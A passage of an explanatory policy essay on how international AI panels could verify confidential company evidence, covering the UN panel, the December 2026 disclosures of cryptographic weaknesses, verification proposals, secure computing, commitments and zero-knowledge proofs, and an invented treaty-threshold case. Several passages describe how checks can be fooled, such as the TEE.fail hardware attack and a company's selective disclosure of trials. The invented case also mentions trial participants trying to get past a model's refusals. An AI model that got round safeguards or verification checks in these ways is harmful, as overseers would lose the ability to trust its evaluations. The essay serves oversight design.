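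Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is likewise a synthesis of research. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise it. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have commented on drafts. This lets them correct errors, but it is different from submitting evidence under agreed terms. The 2026 edition gives no sign of relying on confidential company files.

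Government AI institutes have had an international network since 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the British and American institutes, which have confidential agreements with companies, and Kenya, which has no comparable access. For the network's first joint test, members avoided the problem of secrecy by using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. Whether the British institute could show Kenya an unreleased model's results would presumably depend on its agreement with the company. In its preliminary report, the UN panel lists the network among several venues it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

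The same report describes an information asymmetry at the national level, where government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An international body is further removed from developers, since it usually sees what a government or reviewer has been able to pass on.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), named no algorithm. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

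Britain learned of the findings in a briefing from the United States. Its cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Most other governments apparently knew only what the public announcements contained.

Those announcements were hard to interpret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting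 warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. A finance ministry in a country that had not been briefed was in much the same position as the markets.

Telling very few people at first makes sense for security because it gives defenders time to act. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so an ordinary software patch can't fix them. Users have to replace the affected algorithms throughout their systems, which can take years, and until they do, anyone who knows the method may be able to exploit the weaknesses. The United States was also an obvious government to tell, because both companies are American and its standards agency, NIST, publishes the replacement algorithms.

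This reason applies more strongly to the method than to the name of the affected algorithm, which every government would like to know so it can replace the most exposed systems first. Naming the algorithm would still carry a risk, since attackers would know where to look, and AI models have made the search much faster. The companies' public advice to move to NIST's newer standards is useful even without the name. Without it, other governments mainly lose the ability to judge how urgent the move is and where to begin.

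Other governments also have to trust the United States in the meantime. The NSA protects American networks but also collects foreign intelligence, and a government that learns of a weakness before others do could use it to read their communications. Nothing published suggests that this has happened, but other governments cannot rule it out. The companies have not said when, or under what conditions, they will tell everyone else.

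Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. This suggests a workable rule for a panel: a finding can be open if nobody yet depends on what it breaks, and otherwise it should be restricted, with a set date for reviewing the restriction.

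### Proposals for international agreements

On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for international principles on keeping humans in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain wants to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

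The outline does not appear to settle who would receive the disclosures or how companies could protect secrets in them. If only G20 governments received them, most states would still depend on summaries written by others. Negotiators could avoid this by deciding early which facts every government gets, as the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did when they required that all parties routinely receive declarations.

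In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent approaches to checking whether states keep a future AI agreement without exposing companies' confidential information. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

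These schemes would help establish whether a company had trained a model larger than the rules allowed, or released one without evaluating it. They are less useful for judging whether the evidence supports a scientific conclusion, which is what a technical panel usually has to decide. A monitoring device can show that a company ran an evaluation without showing whether the evaluation was any good.

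The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has suggested a permanent UN platform where developers, governments and scientists could talk, calling it "one promising option". The platform would need rules on evidence before companies could bring anything sensitive to it.

### Technical aids to confidential checking

Suppose a company tells a panel that its model succeeded at 12% of a set of dangerous tasks. The panel wants to check the figure without publishing the tasks or obtaining the model. Several techniques can help, but each leaves a different part of the claim unproven.

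The simplest option is a *supervised reading room*, where experts read the records at a secure site and leave without copies. They can confirm that the records show 12%, and they may notice a flaw in the method. But a company can withhold a file, and experts who can only read a table cannot rerun the statistics. Reading rooms also favour people who live nearby or whose employers will pay for the trip.

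A *secure computing environment* lets experts run their own analysis on data they cannot take away. In one version, the operator checks every result before it leaves. Another version uses special hardware that keeps the computer's memory encrypted and produces a signed record of which program ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1 models. The model's owner does not see the test questions, the auditor does not see the model's weights, and both can check that the agreed program produced the score.

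Some methods for detecting whether a model is being honest need access to the numbers inside it while it runs. The UN panel's preliminary report notes that outsiders can apply these methods to closed models only if trusted evaluators get deeper access. A secure environment could also provide that access without the company handing over the model.

The signed record does not prove that the tested model is the one the company sells, or that the questions were suitable. Its reliability also depends on the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company has if it hosts the evaluation in its own data centre. A neutral host would be safer, but some governments may still object that American companies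 design most of the chips.

A *cryptographic commitment* fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The company uses a public formula called a hash function to turn the file into a short fingerprint, which it gives to the panel. If the company later shows the panel the file, the panel can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches, because changing even one digit in the file would produce a completely different fingerprint.

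The company must add a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short file's contents. If the file held only a score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, a computer could fingerprint all 1,001 possible values in a moment and see which matched.

A commitment proves that a file is unchanged, but it doesn't prove that the file is true or complete. If a company ran 27 tests and committed to the best ten, all ten would pass the check. Commitments are more useful when a company makes them before it knows the results. It could commit to every test plan at the start, much as pesticide companies must now notify EFSA of new studies. A missing result would then be visible, unless the company had never registered the test.

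A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a mathematical statement about hidden data, such as "the model with this fingerprint, given the questions with that fingerprint, scored 12%". The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the model or the questions.

Computer scientists have demonstrated such proofs on real language models, but the proofs require a lot of computing. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took less than 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed an input correctly. At 15 minutes an answer, a test with 1,000 answers would take more than ten days on one machine, and leading models are much larger. In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) produced proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. For now, a panel would probably use such proofs to spot-check a few answers.

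A model can score 12% because it is incapable or because the tester gave it poor instructions. Likewise, even a perfect proof establishes only the statement someone chose to prove. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes a similar point about computer-checked mathematics, where human experts often have to examine the theorem's wording.

The same commentary suggests how other governments might check the December findings. A complete attack is easy to verify by running it. A panel could create new encryption keys and ask the companies to recover them, and success would prove that the weakness was real without revealing the method. If the companies had only made an attack somewhat faster but still impractical, this test would not work and experts would have to read the argument itself.

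### A constructed example

This case and its numbers are invented. A treaty requires special safeguards for any AI model that scores at least 60 out of 100 on a standard biology test, a threshold set in an annex. One party proposes lowering it to 45, because published studies suggest that models scoring between 45 and 60 already help beginners plan dangerous work. The technical panel has to advise on the proposal.

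A company whose model scores 52 would have to add safeguards if the threshold were lowered. It offers the panel the results of an unpublished trial in which 200 beginners tried to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Half used the model and half had only the internet. Twenty succeeded with the model and 17 without it. The company argues that a difference of three percentage points does not justify a lower threshold.

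Before opening the company's file, the panel writes a draft based only on public evidence. On that evidence, the panel would advise lowering the threshold to 45. It then asks the company to divide its evidence into three groups.

| Group | Evidence | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Success rates, number of participants, tools and time allowed, score on the standard test | Everyone |
| Panel-only | Computing power compared with the company's previous model; how it filtered the training data | All panel members who have signed a secrecy agreement |
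| Security-restricted | The exact tasks, the participants' plans and the prompts that got round the model's safeguards | A small group of experts, at a secure site |

*Justifying each claim.* The company marks the entire file confidential. The treaty's secretariat sends it back and asks what harm disclosing each item would cause, to whom and for how long. The company replies that publishing the success rates would hurt sales. The secretariat rejects this because the treaty, like the Stockholm Convention, does not allow safety results to be kept secret. It agrees to keep the computing power figure confidential for two years, after which newer models will have made it less valuable.

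Items are restricted if disclosing them would endanger the public. A biosecurity specialist with no ties to the company checks the "restricted" label and rechecks it every year. Without this check, a company could describe an embarrassing result as dangerous.

*Listing all the tests.* The panel requires a signed list of every related test the company has run, whatever the result. The list shows four trials, and in each, 17 of the 100 people who had only the internet succeeded.

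| Trial | What participants could use | Successes out of 100 with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the one the company offered) | Chat only | 20 |
| 2 | Chat, with more time | 26 |
| 3 | Chat and search tools | 28 |
| 4 | Search tools and prompts written by an expert | 30 |

The company had disclosed selectively. Even by itself, the first trial was weak evidence, because with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in the internet group's favour to 14 points in the model group's. Together, the four trials give an average difference of 9 points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 15. The average mixes different setups, so the panel also considers which setups a real user could copy. The third trial is more relevant than the first because search tools are widely available.

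To check whether the company's list of trials is complete, the panel compares it with invoices from the laboratory that recruited the participants and interviews two employees who have not seen the company's answers. The panel could still miss a trial that the company ran in secret with its own staff.

*Choosing who sees the restricted evidence.* The panel selects five experts, one from each of the UN's regional groups. The company may object to a particular person and give reasons, but cannot veto anyone. All five experts read the same material and record any disagreement. The treaty's budget pays for their travel and time. By comparison, the EU's scientific panel limits access to three members.

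One of the five sees that several participants in the first trial spent most of their session trying to get past the model's refusals. The low success rate may therefore be due more to the safeguards than to limits in the model's knowledge. The panel can publish that observation without revealing any prompts.

*Stating how far the advice depends on secret evidence.* The panel rewrites its advice using the whole file and still recommends 45. In its public statement, it explains that it considered four unpublished trials by one company, that five named experts read the restricted parts, and that the recommendation is the same without the restricted and panel-only evidence. A party that distrusts the company or the experts can check the case for 45 against the open results and the published studies.

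The two drafts might have conflicted. Suppose the restricted material had convinced the experts that the trials greatly exaggerated the danger, and they had advised staying at 60. The panel would have to tell the parties that they could not see the evidence behind this advice. It could recommend keeping 60 for only one year while two government institutes in different regions repeated the trial. The parties could act on this temporary decision, and the company would have a reason to release more of its evidence.

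The company has three weeks to reply to the draft. It can correct factual errors and point out any secrets the draft still contains, but it cannot change the conclusions. The company replies that the fourth trial is unrealistic because beginners do not have prompts written by experts, and the panel publishes this reply beside its advice. Rival companies, scientists and environmental or consumer groups can also respond to the open evidence, so the panel does not hear only from the company.

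The company may withdraw its file before the experts open it. If it does, the panel publishes a one-line note giving the date and the subject, a step the Stockholm code does not require. Once the experts have opened the file, the company can reclaim its trade secrets, but the panel keeps the open safety results and the list of tests.

If the company withdraws early, the panel issues its first draft and gives no weight to the favourable trial, so it must write that draft before anyone reads the file. Experts cannot forget what they have read, but the parties can at least compare the final advice with a draft that the secret evidence did not influence.

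### Refusals, leaks and unequal access

Companies may refuse these terms. The company in the example has a reason to take part, because the public evidence already favours a lower threshold and silence would not help it. A company with damaging results and no public evidence against it would do better to stay away. The list of tests does not solve this, since only companies that submit something have to supply a list. The parties would need to require the list by law from every company on their territory that trains models above a certain size.

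Such a law would depend mainly on the American and Chinese governments. According to the UN panel's preliminary report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, so the two countries produced 88% of the total. The American government objected to the UN panel when the General Assembly appointed its members. Its representative said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported, and criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. A panel could still work with companies that volunteered, but it would then have to be especially careful to report which companies had not.

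Leaks are also a reasonable fear, and governments may worry about them more than companies do. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest during the appointments, involving an expert nominated by Russia. A promise not to take instructions may not protect someone whose government pressures their family or employer. Keeping the most dangerous material at a secure site limits what an expert could take away, but they could still pass on what they remember.

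Some evidence should probably never reach the panel. A working method for breaking encryption would be valuable to almost every intelligence service, and the panel can advise people to change algorithms without it. The panel needs proof that the weakness exists, a list of the affected systems and a reliable estimate of how long they will remain safe. It could ask for only this information and say openly that it had not examined the method.

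Restricted access may also favour rich states even if the rules are the same for everyone. The UN panel reported that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Five regional seats would do little to correct this imbalance if only universities in wealthy countries can spare a suitable expert for several weeks. The organisers could hold sessions in several regions, train younger specialists and let them work beside experienced ones. This would cost money, and the UN panel acknowledges support from only three governments and one private fund.

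Even if a few well-chosen experts read a confidential file competently, they could still fail to convince governments that had no part in choosing them. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

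Rich states would keep one advantage under any of these arrangements. The British and American governments may already know what a company's file contains before a treaty meeting, because of their institutes' tests. But the treaty could require any delegation whose government has seen unpublished evidence on the question to say so, and to name the company and the subject. Other delegations would then know whom to ask, and could postpone the vote until they had an answer.
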